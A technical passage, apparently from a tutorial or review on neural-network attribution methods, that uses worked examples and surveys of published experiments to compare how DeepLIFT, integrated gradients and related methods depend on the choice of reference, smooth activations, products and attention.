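DeepLIFT and integrated gradients avoid the zero gradient by comparing the image with a reference, so the attributions depend on which reference we choose. For Network A, o = 0.1 + 0.2·ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 2), the reference has been (0, 0) so far. If we use (−1, 0) instead, the pre-activation on the reference is −1 + 0 + 2 = 1 and the output is 0.3. For the image (−1, −1), the unit is inactive and the output is 0.1, which is 0.2 lower. The Rescale multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, and x2 contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. x1 contributes 0 because its value is the same in the image and the reference.

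| Reference | Output on the reference | Change in output at (−1, −1) | Attributions to x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.4 | (−0.133, −0.267) |
| (−1, 0) | 0.3 | −0.2 | (0, −0.2) |
| (0, −1) | 0.1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | −1 | (−0.333, −0.667) |

Integrated gradients gives the same values. All four rows are complete, meaning the attributions in each row sum to the change in output from the reference to the image. Each row correctly explains a different change. In the third row, the unit outputs 0 on both the reference and the image, so the attributions are all zero, like the gradient map.

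### Pixels that match the reference

Gradient-times-difference is a version of gradient-times-input with an explicit reference. It gives pixel i the attribution (x_i − x_i⁰)·∂S/∂x_i. The Rescale rule and integrated gradients also multiply by x_i − x_i⁰, so all three methods give zero attribution to any pixel that has the same value as in the reference.

A classifier might detect a dark ball on a light background with the logit S = x_b − x_c, where x_b is the brightness of the background and x_c is the brightness of the ball. For a black ball on a white background, x_b = 1 and x_c = 0, so S = 1.

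| Reference | Attribution to the background | Attribution to the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

This classifier is linear, so ReLUs do not cause the problem. It also appears in real photographs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) applied integrated gradients with a black reference to a photograph of a killer whale, and the map did not highlight the black parts of the whale. In the article's medical example, an all-zero reference gives no importance to a patient's blood sugar level of 0, even though that level would be fatal.

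A reference is meant to represent missing features, which a method should not highlight. These zeros are therefore reasonable where black means that nothing is there, as it does around a handwritten digit. But a whale's black skin is part of what the classifier has to recognise, so the zeros are not justified there.

The zeros can also distort tests of attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues claimed that trained and random networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the similarity partly to ignoring the signs of the attributions and partly to including pixels that match the reference. Integrated gradients assigns those pixels zero for any network, which makes any two maps look more alike.

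### The hidden reference of gradient-times-input

Gradient-times-input implicitly uses an all-zero reference, even though the user never chooses one. How this reference looks depends on the preprocessing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is a black image. If the programmer subtracted the average colour of the training images, as many do, it is a plain image of that colour.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2, the average brightness is 0.45, and the logit has a derivative of 0.5 with respect to that pixel. The pixel's attribution is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 without centring and (0.2 − 0.45) × 0.5 = −0.125 with centring. The pixel therefore counts for the class in the first map and against it in the second, even though the two networks may make identical predictions.

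Programmers often also divide the centred values by their standard deviation, but this does not change the product, because zero still represents the same original pixel value. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the pixel's value becomes −1 and the derivative becomes 0.125, so the product is still −0.125. The same ambiguity affects any software that uses zeros as the reference by default.

### Shifting every input by a constant

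Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this ambiguity into a test. They add a constant image m to every input and change the biases of the first layer to compensate. For one linear unit with z = w·x + b, the new input is x + m and the new bias is b − w·m, so

z_new = w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b = z

The pre-activation is unchanged, and so are all later activations, the predictions and the gradient. Kindermans and colleagues argue that attributions should not change either, a requirement they call input invariance.

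In Network A, adding 1 to both inputs changes the hidden bias from 2 to 2 − 3 = −1. The input (1, 1) becomes (2, 2), and the output is 1.1 in both versions.

| Method | Original network at (1, 1) | Shifted network at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Gradient-times-input | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) in both | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.333, 0.667) |
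| Integrated gradients, reference shifted to (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) |

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a handwritten-digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and an accuracy of 98.3%. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. The maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation stayed the same, but those from gradient-times-input, LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference changed, as expected, because zero meant black before the shift and white after it.

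Integrated gradients with a black reference passed this test because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data set, which changed with the shift. The method failed when they added a chequered pattern instead, because a uniform image no longer corresponded to the original black one.

They then used a shift to produce a misleading map on purpose. If s is the desired map and g is the gradient at the digit, gradient-times-input returns s when each pixel's shift is

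m = s/g − x

The shift s was a hand-drawn cat, with values limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient-times-input, LRP and integrated gradients with either reference, although the classifier's predictions did not change.

The usual reply is that the reference should shift with the image. Then (x + m) − (x⁰ + m) = x − x⁰, and the gradients along the path stay the same, so the attributions cannot change. The last row of the table shows this for Network A. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) repeated the digit experiment and recovered the original map by shifting the all-zero reference.

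Tan reports that this failed for a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that integrated gradients cannot handle shifts that differ between pixels. The algebra contradicts that conclusion, because m can have a different value at every pixel. An error in the experiment seems more likely. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the general property, affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when the input, the reference and the model all change to a new scale together. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the example of a model that uses temperature, where the attribution should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A reference of 0 °C then has to become 32 °F, because 0 °F is a much colder temperature.

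The reply holds for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, but not for gradient-times-input, which has no reference to shift. Kindermans and colleagues are still right about the practical danger. A viewer who would notice a cat in a map of a digit might miss an equally misleading map for a sound recording. Describing the reference as an actual image, instead of as "zeros", removes most of the ambiguity.

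### Common references for photographs

| Reference | What the attributions explain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The effect of adding light and colour to a dark frame | Black pixels get zero |
| Mean colour | The effect of departures from the average colour | Pixels of that colour get zero |
| Blurred copy of the image | The effect of fine detail | Smooth areas get little |
| Random noise | The effect of replacing noise with the photograph | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
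| Maximum distance | The effect of moving each pixel from its farthest possible value | The reference contains the object's outline |
| Photographs from the training set | The effect of what sets this image apart from others | The average needs many samples |

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses all of these except mean colour. No pixel matches its value in the maximum-distance reference, but that reference is close to a negative of the photograph, so it no longer represents missing information.

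The noise can also be centred on the photograph, which makes the method resemble SmoothGrad. In a ReLU network, if the noise is too weak to switch any unit on or off, the gradient is constant, so the positive and negative differences cancel and every pixel's average attribution is zero.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) proposes removing the reference as a parameter by following a path of blurred images to the photograph. The most blurred image, where the path starts, still serves as a reference.

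### Averaging over many references

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest using several references when no single one is clearly right. For DNA, they used several shuffled versions of each sequence as references and averaged the results. Deep SHAP also averages DeepLIFT's attributions over its references. With the references (0, 0) and (−1, 0), the average attributions for Network A at (−1, −1) are (−0.067, −0.233). These sum to −0.3, which is the network's output at (−1, −1), 0.1, minus its average output on the references, 0.4.

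Expected gradients, a method of Erion and colleagues, applies the idea to integrated gradients. It draws a new reference r_j and a new position α_j on the path for each of k samples:

EG_i(x) ≈ (1/k)·Σ_j (x_i − r_ij)·[∂F/∂x_i at r_j + α_j·(x − r_j)]

Here r_ij is the value of pixel i in reference j, and α_j is a random number between 0 and 1. Each sample needs only one gradient, instead of a whole path of gradients for every reference. However, with the same number of gradients, the total converges more slowly than with integrated gradients. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Deep SHAP and expected gradients approach the same values, because the Rescale rule and integrated gradients agree there for every reference.

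Averaging the attributions from several reference images is different from using the average of those images as a single reference. For Network A, the reference (0, 0) gives attributions of (−0.133, −0.267) and the reference (−4, 0) gives (0, 0), so the average attributions are (−0.067, −0.133). The average of the two references is (−2, 0). The hidden unit outputs 0 on this reference, and the attributions are (0, 0).

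Averaging over several references does not always solve the problem of invisible colours either. In a linear classifier, the average attribution is the pixel's weight multiplied by its difference from the average reference value. If half the references were black and half were white, a grey ball would still get zero, because the positive attributions from one half would cancel the negative ones from the other. In a nonlinear classifier, they may not cancel exactly.

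Using photographs from the training set as references also assigns importance to the background. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises expected gradients for often overestimating the importance of irrelevant background. A plain blue sky differs from most other photographs at almost every pixel, so the gradient at those pixels is multiplied by a large difference. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) weights each reference by a fitness score. Its default set has six references: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two random images.

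### Unnatural inputs and neutral outputs

Training sets seldom contain all-black images or squares of noise, so a classifier's output on them may mean little. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, blacked out part of the farmland in an aerial photograph, and the classifier's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, the score was still 0.38. They used occlusion, but DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with a black reference also depend on the classifier's response to black pixels. Klotz and colleagues add that zero has no physical meaning in thermal images.

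Medical images raise similar problems. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that covering part of a tissue slide with zeros or a solid colour creates artefacts that look nothing like tissue. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) also rejects the average of the data set, which favours the most common class, and random patches, which may come from the same class as the slide. For a slide with a tumour, it takes its reference from slides without one. The attributions then concern how the tissue differs from tissue without a tumour, which a pathologist might want to know.

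Using real images as references reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because integrated gradients and expected gradients also run the network on blends of the image and the reference. An equal blend of a goldfinch photo and a fire engine photo, for example, is not a natural photograph. DeepLIFT runs the network only on the image and the reference themselves.

Another approach defines neutrality by the classifier's output. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that the reference should lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier prefers neither class. They search the boundary for a suitable point for each input, but have tested the method only on synthetic data. Tan looks for the image that makes the class probabilities as equal as possible. In small artificial data sets where the relevant features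 were known, uniform references close to that image gave the most accurate attributions.

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the user may choose any reference, whatever the model's output on it, though it prefers an all-zero image. Completeness holds for any reference, so the arithmetic allows this. A reference with a neutral output makes the total easier to interpret, because the attributions then explain nearly all of the evidence for the class. But a neutral output is not enough to determine which reference to use. In the black ball example, the logit is 0 on the black, grey and white references, yet the three maps differ.

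### How much the choice matters in practice

The choice of reference changes the maps from real classifiers. Morasso and colleagues list earlier studies that found this with brain scans, geoscientific data and photographs. They also cite a comparison by Arras and colleagues, in which a mean image or the mean value of each channel gave better results than an all-zero reference.

Even so, black remains a common choice. Myana and colleagues describe a black reference as standard practice and used one for all the path-based methods in their experiments.

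*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several references on 1,000 photographs, using the classifier Inception V4. References drawn from the training set or from uniform noise did better than most others when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels. The blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. This suggests that a reference's score depends partly on how closely it resembles the test's replacement pixels. When the test instead removed a box around the centre of the map, all the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. The article reaches no conclusion about which reference is best.

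### Reporting the choice

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Sarpong and Commey shorten the question to "Compared to what?" They argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, recommend that researchers publish those assumptions with every heatmap, and propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. *FRInGe* (2026) also warns that different references can give qualitatively different explanations.

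A reader needs to know what a single reference looks like before preprocessing, how the programmer preprocessed it, and what the classifier outputs for it. For an average over several references, the reader also needs to know where they came from and how many there were. If the conclusion depends on one region of the image, the calculation is worth repeating with a second reference that differs from the image there. A grey reference would work for the whale image. If the whale's black skin then becomes bright in the map, the first reference caused the earlier zero.

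## Smooth activations, products and attention

Saliency methods still need a reference when a classifier has no ReLUs. Many classifiers use smooth activation functions, whose derivative is almost never exactly zero. But the derivative can be close to zero for a unit that contributed a lot, and it can even have the wrong sign. Some newer classifiers also multiply activations, which causes a separate problem for methods that pass contributions back through the network.

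### GELU and SiLU

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smooth replacement for the ReLU:

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from a standard normal distribution is below z. The formula gives the average output of a unit that passes on z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs 0. At z = 3 the output is almost 3, and at z = −3 it is −0.004. *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI with High-Accuracy Accelerated Softmax & GELU* (2024) describes the GELU as widely adopted and names the Vision Transformer, an image classifier, among the networks that use it. The SiLU differs from the GELU only in using the logistic function σ(z) in place of Φ(z), according to the survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024).

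*Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the derivative of the GELU as

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z·φ(z)

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. For z below about −0.75 the derivative is negative, because the function dips to −0.17 there and then climbs back towards 0 as z falls further. The slope is steepest in this region at z = −√2, where it is −0.129. At z = −5 it is only −0.000007, so a strongly negative pre-activation blocks the gradient almost as completely as it does in a ReLU.

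### Network A with a GELU

Replacing the ReLU in Network A gives

o = 0.1 + 0.2·GELU(x1 + 2·x2 + 2)

From the reference (0, 0) to the input (−1, −1), the pre-activation again falls from 2 to −1. The unit's output falls from 1.954 to −0.159, so o falls by 0.423. The derivative at −1 is 0.159 − 0.242 = −0.083, while the Rescale ratio, the average slope between the two pre-activations, is (−2.113)/(−3) = 0.704.

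| Activation | Change in output | Derivative at −1 | Rescale ratio | Gradient-times-input | DeepLIFT, Rescale rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −0.400 | 0 | 0.667 | (0, 0) | (−0.133, −0.267) |
| GELU | −0.423 | −0.083 | 0.704 | (0.017, 0.033) | (−0.141, −0.282) |
| SiLU | −0.406 | 0.072 | 0.677 | (−0.014, −0.029) | (−0.135, −0.271) |

With the GELU, gradient-times-input gives both inputs small positive scores, although the inputs together lowered the output. With the SiLU, the scores have the right signs but add up to only about a tenth of the drop. Integrated gradients gives the same values as the Rescale rule in every row, as it did with the ReLU.

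The GELU's negative derivative correctly measures sensitivity. Raising x1 slightly from −1 would lower the output slightly, because the unit is on the downward-sloping part of the curve.

A saliency map of this network would show the inputs in the right proportion, since x2 has twice the derivative of x1 and also contributed twice as much. Adding another path, the term 0.1·GELU(−x1), changes the gradient to (−0.125, −0.033). The map then shows x1 almost four times as bright as x2, although x2 contributed about five times as much as x1 under Rescale (−0.282 compared with −0.057).

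Gradient-times-input also gives poor attributions for network B when a GELU replaces the ReLU. The output rises by exactly 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the Rescale rule gives each input 0.5, but gradient-times-input gives each input −0.083.

### Why products count an effect twice

Replacing each activation function's derivative with an average slope is enough for DeepLIFT as long as the network only adds and applies functions of one input. Ancona and colleagues give an example in which it also multiplies:

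h = ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2)

For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the left-hand factor a rises from 0 to 2, with a Rescale ratio of 2/3, and the right-hand factor b rises from 0 to 1, with a ratio of 1. The output rises from 0 to 2. If the multiplication keeps its ordinary derivative, the signal going back is b = 1 for a and a = 2 for b. Input x1 is then attributed 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2, and x2 is attributed 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. These attributions total 4, twice the rise in the output.

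To see why, write a⁰ and b⁰ for the values on the reference. The change in the product is

Δ(ab) = b⁰·Δa + a⁰·Δb + Δa·Δb

The last term is a joint effect, which occurs only when both factors change. The ordinary derivatives give b·Δa + a·Δb, which includes the joint effect twice because b = b⁰ + Δb and a = a⁰ + Δa. In the example, both factors are 0 on the reference, so the joint effect is the whole output.

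"Not Just A Black Box", the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, already had a remedy, which is to give each factor half of the joint effect. The multipliers are

m(a, ab) = b⁰ + Δb/2 and m(b, ab) = a⁰ + Δa/2

In other words, each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's values on the reference and on the image.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 3 | 2 | 5 |
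| Rescale rule, ordinary derivative for the product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rescale rule, 2016 product rule | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

Integrated gradients needs no special rule for products, but it divides the credit differently from the product rule. On the path (3α, α), the left-hand factor stays at 0 for the first third, so the rise in x2 over that stretch has no effect on the output and x2 gets less credit. The product rule uses only the two ends of the path, so it can't account for which factor rises first. Its equal split matches the Shapley values because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed.

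Ancona and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT loses completeness when a network contains products. They also report that it failed to give meaningful results for recurrent networks with gates, which multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1. This criticism applies to their version of DeepLIFT, which changes the backward step only at activation functions. The 2016 rule restores completeness but does not guarantee a sensible map.

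The double counting also affects Srinivas and Fleuret's formula, in which the gradient-times-input terms and the bias terms add up to the output. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that if the terms for each of two functions add up to that function's output, the terms for their product add up to twice the product's output. In the example above, the input terms are 3 and 2 and the bias term is −1, so they add up to 4, twice the output.

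A GELU can be read as a product, z·Φ(z), with z as the signal and Φ(z) as the gate. Its derivative is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where the first term comes from differentiating the signal and the second from differentiating the gate. At z = −1 these terms are 0.159 and −0.242, so the wrong sign in Network A comes from the gate term. Basic LRP uses f(z)/z, which equals Φ(z), so it keeps only the signal term.

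### Attention weights

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. Its attention layers let the patches exchange information. The output for patch i is

Σ_j A_ij·v_j

where v_j, the "value" of patch j, is the information it offers, and A_ij is the attention weight, which determines how much of it patch i takes. The layer calculates a score for each pair of patches and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Both the weights and the values depend on the image, so every term in the sum is a product of two changing numbers.

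Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.5 on the reference to 0.9 on the image, and one entry of the value vector rises from 1 to 2. Their product rises by 1.3, from 0.5 to 1.8. With the ordinary derivatives at the image, the weight's contribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the value's is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is 0.4 too much in total. The product rule gives 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3.

Attention weights can also saturate. With only two patches, a patch's weight is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the difference rises from 0 on the reference to 6 on the image, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.998. The derivative at 6 is 0.0025, but the average slope from 0 to 6 is 0.083, more than 30 times as large. Shrikumar and colleagues made the same point in 2016 about the gates in recurrent networks, which have gradients close to zero when they are fully open or closed.

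*Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that LayerNorm causes a similar difficulty in vision transformers. LayerNorm shifts and rescales the numbers that describe a patch, using their own mean and variance, so the scaling factor also changes with the image. Some methods avoid both problems by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics as constants. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes an LRP rule of this kind, which gives all the relevance to the value and none to the attention weight. A programmer can implement it by blocking the gradient through the attention weight and computing gradient-times-input.

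Fixing the attention weights removes the double counting, but it also gives no credit to a patch that affected the output only by redirecting attention. AttnLRP, which *Playing the network backward* also discusses, passes relevance back through the softmax and the attention scores. *DeltaTrace* (2026) is closer to DeepLIFT. It runs a language model on an input and a reference, calculates a slope for each operation from the two runs, and passes these slopes back through the attention layers.

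The choice of method can matter more in these networks, even among complete methods. Sarpong and Commey list attention among the layers for which the Rescale rule and integrated gradients can produce different attributions, and they recommend treating the two as distinct methods for those layers.

### MambaLIFT

The most detailed extension of DeepLIFT to such a network is for VMamba, an image classifier that uses a state-space model instead of attention. Its layers read the patches one after another, in four different directions, and keep a running summary called the state. At step t, the state is

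h_t = Ā_t·h_{t−1} + τ_t·B_t·u_t

Here u_t describes the current patch, Ā_t controls how much of the old state remains, and τ_t and B_t control how much of the patch enters the state. All of these depend on the image. An earlier method, MambaLRP, treats τ_t and B_t as constants. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, instead assigns contributions to them.

MambaLIFT uses the Rescale rule for GELUs and SiLUs and the 2016 product rule for Ā_t·h_{t−1}. It also treats LayerNorm as a product of the centred values and the shared scaling factor. For the three-way product τ_t·B_t·u_t, each factor gets its own effect, half of each joint effect it has with one other factor, and a third of the joint effect of all three. If all three are 0 on the reference, each gets a third of the product, whereas ordinary derivatives would count the product three times.

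When Kakati and Puhan left these joint effects out of the three-way product, the attributions added up to −0.7% of the change in the logit instead of 100%. Giving each joint effect to whichever factor changes last kept the total at 100% but changed the map. The new map's rank correlation with the original was about 0.83 for one order of the factors and 0.85 for another.

Kakati and Puhan scored the maps with the same kind of pixel test that Miglani and colleagues used for Split IG. A larger area between the two curves means a better ranking. Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the mean colour and averaged the score over 1,000 photographs. A random ranking scored 0.01 on both sizes of the model.

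| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients, four noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT, four noise references | 4.16 | 3.81 |

Gradient-times-input scored barely better than chance, even though the network has smooth activations. The test does not show how much tiny derivatives, products and noise each contributed to this. MambaLIFT had the highest score, but its lead over MambaLRP almost disappeared when the test blurred the pixels instead of replacing them with the mean colour.

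Much of MambaLIFT's score also comes from its rule for convolutional layers, which is unrelated to smooth activations or products. It is a variant of an LRP rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's overall change. On the 1,000 photographs used for tuning, replacing it with DeepLIFT's ordinary Linear rule lowered the score from 4.10 to 2.79. Integrated gradients with the same references scored 2.52, so DeepLIFT's own rules, extended to products, seem to give only a modest improvement over integrated gradients in this test. MambaLIFT was also slower, taking 2.2 seconds per image with one reference on the smaller model, compared with 0.19 seconds for integrated gradients with 30 steps. This is partly because MambaLIFT calculates with higher numerical precision.

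MambaLIFT's attributions summed to the change in the logit to within about one part in ten million. But when Kakati and Puhan planted errors in their code, the sum stayed exact despite one of the errors, a wrong SiLU derivative for units whose input had not changed. They detected that error only by checking that the multipliers approach the ordinary gradient when the reference is very close to the image.

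They also reset individual parts of the network to their reference values and compared the resulting change in the logit with each part's attribution. The rank correlation was between 0.24 and 0.33 for the whole state-space branch of a layer, depending on the reference, and slightly negative for the contributions carried forward by the state. Some disagreement is expected, since in Network B each input contributes 0.5 but resetting either one alone changes nothing. Still, these correlations are too low for an engineer to use the attributions to predict what will happen if part of the network is switched off.

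### The same failure inside language models

Researchers also use gradients to find which components of a language model are responsible for a behaviour. In the direct method, activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation between the two prompts by the gradient. This is gradient-times-difference applied to hidden units instead of pixels.

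Gradient-based attribution also fails when the gradient is close to zero, not just when it is exactly zero. *EAP-GP* examined a connection in GPT-2, a language model that uses GELUs, and found that averaging the gradient along a straight line between the two activations only partly helped, because the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the line. Myana and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the output is flat at both ends of the path and changes quickly in between.

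*EAP-GP* compared the methods on sentences that mention two people and stop just before a name. In one, Amy and Laura get a snack and Laura decides to give it to someone, so the model should continue with "Amy". Each method selected 2.5% of the model's connections to keep, and the rest received activations from an altered prompt. A score of 100% means that the reduced model does as well as the full one. The single gradient scored 56.9%, the straight-line path scored 62.4%, and a path that adapts to the model scored 80.1%. The adaptive path took almost five times as long as the straight-line path. On a simpler task about years, all three methods scored above 96%.

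Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where the error comes from. For a unit with pre-activation z and activation a = f(z), the curvature of the output M has two parts:

d²M/dz² = (dM/da)·f″(z) + (d²M/da²)·f′(z)²

The left-hand term comes from the unit's own activation function and the right-hand term from the layers after the unit. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with f″(z) alone gave errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction. Using the whole network's curvature instead usually helped. For GPT-2 on the task with the two names, it reduced the error from 18% to 12% with one correction and to 3% with five smaller ones.

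They conclude that most of the error comes from the downstream network and not from the local activation function. The 750% figure probably overstates this, because their local correction omits the factor dM/da. Another of their results is also evidence against the conclusion. Their correction reduced the error by 56–67% when they patched neurons before the activation function, but by only 2–7% when they patched them after it. They say the second reduction was small because the network responds almost linearly to changes made after the activation function. If so, the neuron's own activation function causes much of the error when the neuron is patched before it. The conclusion is more convincing for attention heads, where the correction reduced the error by 72–90%.

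If the finding also held for image classifiers, it would count against repairing only the units nearest to the pixels. For example, when x rises from 0 to 2 in a network with h = ReLU(x) and y = ReLU(1 − h), the output falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the outer unit is off. Repairing the inner unit changes nothing, since its derivative and its Rescale ratio are both 1. DeepLIFT avoids this failure by also using a ratio of ½ at the outer unit, which gives x the correct attribution of −1. But it still computes each ratio separately, so it can miss effects that depend on how several units respond together. The size of those effects in image classifiers is unknown, because Zhang and Wang tested only language models.

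## Experiments on whether the maps are accurate

We can check an attribution by hand for Networks A and B, but nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained photograph classifier, so researchers test the maps indirectly. They erase pixels and watch the logit, scramble the network's weights, or build images in which some regions cannot affect the output. Most of these tests rank whole methods, which usually differ in more than how they treat inactive ReLUs, so a better score does not necessarily show that the zero gradient was the problem.

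### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues ran their main image test in 2017 on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Their classifier had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and an accuracy of 99.2%. They took 1,000 test images of one digit, such as an 8, and used each method to decide which pixels to erase to turn it into another digit, such as a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted the attribution for the target class from the attribution for the original class:

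d_i = A_i(original) − A_i(target)

They then erased the pixels with the highest positive d_i, up to 157 of the 784, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target class. The log-odds between two classes are the difference between their logits.

This test could expose the zero-gradient error in a case like Network B. At (1, 1), gradient-times-input gives both inputs 0, so the procedure would erase nothing. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5, so the procedure would erase both and the output would fall from 1 to 0. If this error were common in the digit classifier, integrated gradients should have clearly outperformed gradient-times-input, but the two did about equally well. Integrated gradients also scored the same with 5 steps as with 10. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and jumps at thresholds are not common on MNIST.

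The inference is reasonable but indirect. The test uses only the ranking of the pixels, so a method could underestimate every contribution by half and still erase the right pixels. The test also covers only one small network and very simple images. For photographs, the 2016 paper on DeepLIFT gives example pictures but no scores.

DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did best. Fixing zero gradients probably explains little of its lead, because integrated gradients also fixes them and did no better for it. The Rescale rule also did worse than RevealCancel, and the two differ only in how they treat contributions that cancel. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative signals and so distinguishes badly between classes. It may also have selected black background pixels, which were erased to no effect, because it does not multiply by the pixel's value.

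Tests on DNA sequences have a partly known answer, because the experimenter can plant the patterns that decide the class. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 200-letter sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from those containing only one. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT marked both patterns and gradient-times-input missed GATA. That network used PReLUs, which pass on a learned fraction of a negative pre-activation instead of zero, so the failure did not require a gradient of exactly zero. A larger test in 2017 used the patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. On the task that required both patterns, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule all occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule both repair the zero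 gradient, so the cause was more likely the way the network combined the patterns. Gradient-times-input scores also rose suddenly at a certain strength of match and then hardly distinguished strong matches from very strong ones, while scores from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT rose gradually. The earlier example of ReLU(x − 10) shows the same jump at the threshold.

### Removing random sets of pixels

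Erasing the highest-ranked pixels tests only the top of the ranking. Ancona and colleagues instead remove random sets of n pixels and compare the sum of their attributions with the change in the output. A method satisfies their property, Sensitivity-n, if for every set T of n pixels

Σ_(i in T) A_i = S(x) − S(x with the pixels in T set to 0)

If n is the total number of pixels, this is completeness with an all-zero reference. If n is 1, it is the definition of occlusion. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare can satisfy the property for every n unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per pixel cannot describe how pixels interact. Network A at (−1, −1) is an example:

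| Inputs set to 0 | True difference | Gradient-times-input | DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | −0.133 | 0 |
| x2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.267 | −0.2 |
| Both | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

No method can pass the test outright, so Ancona and colleagues measured a correlation instead. For each image and each value of n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels and correlated the summed attributions with the true differences in output. They varied n from one pixel to about 80% of the image and averaged the results over about 1,000 inputs per data set. The networks included several digit classifiers, a classifier for small photographs, Inception-v3 and two text classifiers.

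Occlusion did best for very small sets, as its definition implies, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave very similar results except in a network with products, so Ancona and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT as a faster substitute. In a shallow text classifier, all the methods agreed and had almost perfect correlations, because the network was close to linear.

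The results on Inception-v3 were much weaker. All the gradient-based methods, including DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the logit. Fixing the zero-gradient problem therefore did not make the signs of the attributions reliable in this large photograph classifier. This may be partly due to the noise that integrated gradients picks up on the flat part of its path. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree closely with each other, but that does not show that either is accurate.

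Sensitivity-n comes closer than most tests to isolating the zero-gradient error, because the error should appear as n grows. At (1, 1) in Network B, removing either input alone changes nothing, so gradient-times-input passes at n = 1 and fails only at n = 2, when both inputs are removed. But a low correlation at large n could also come from units that are off at the reference but on at the input, because gradient-times-input exaggerates their effect. The correlation also ignores scale, so a method that gave every pixel a tenth of its contribution would score as well as one that gave the full amount.

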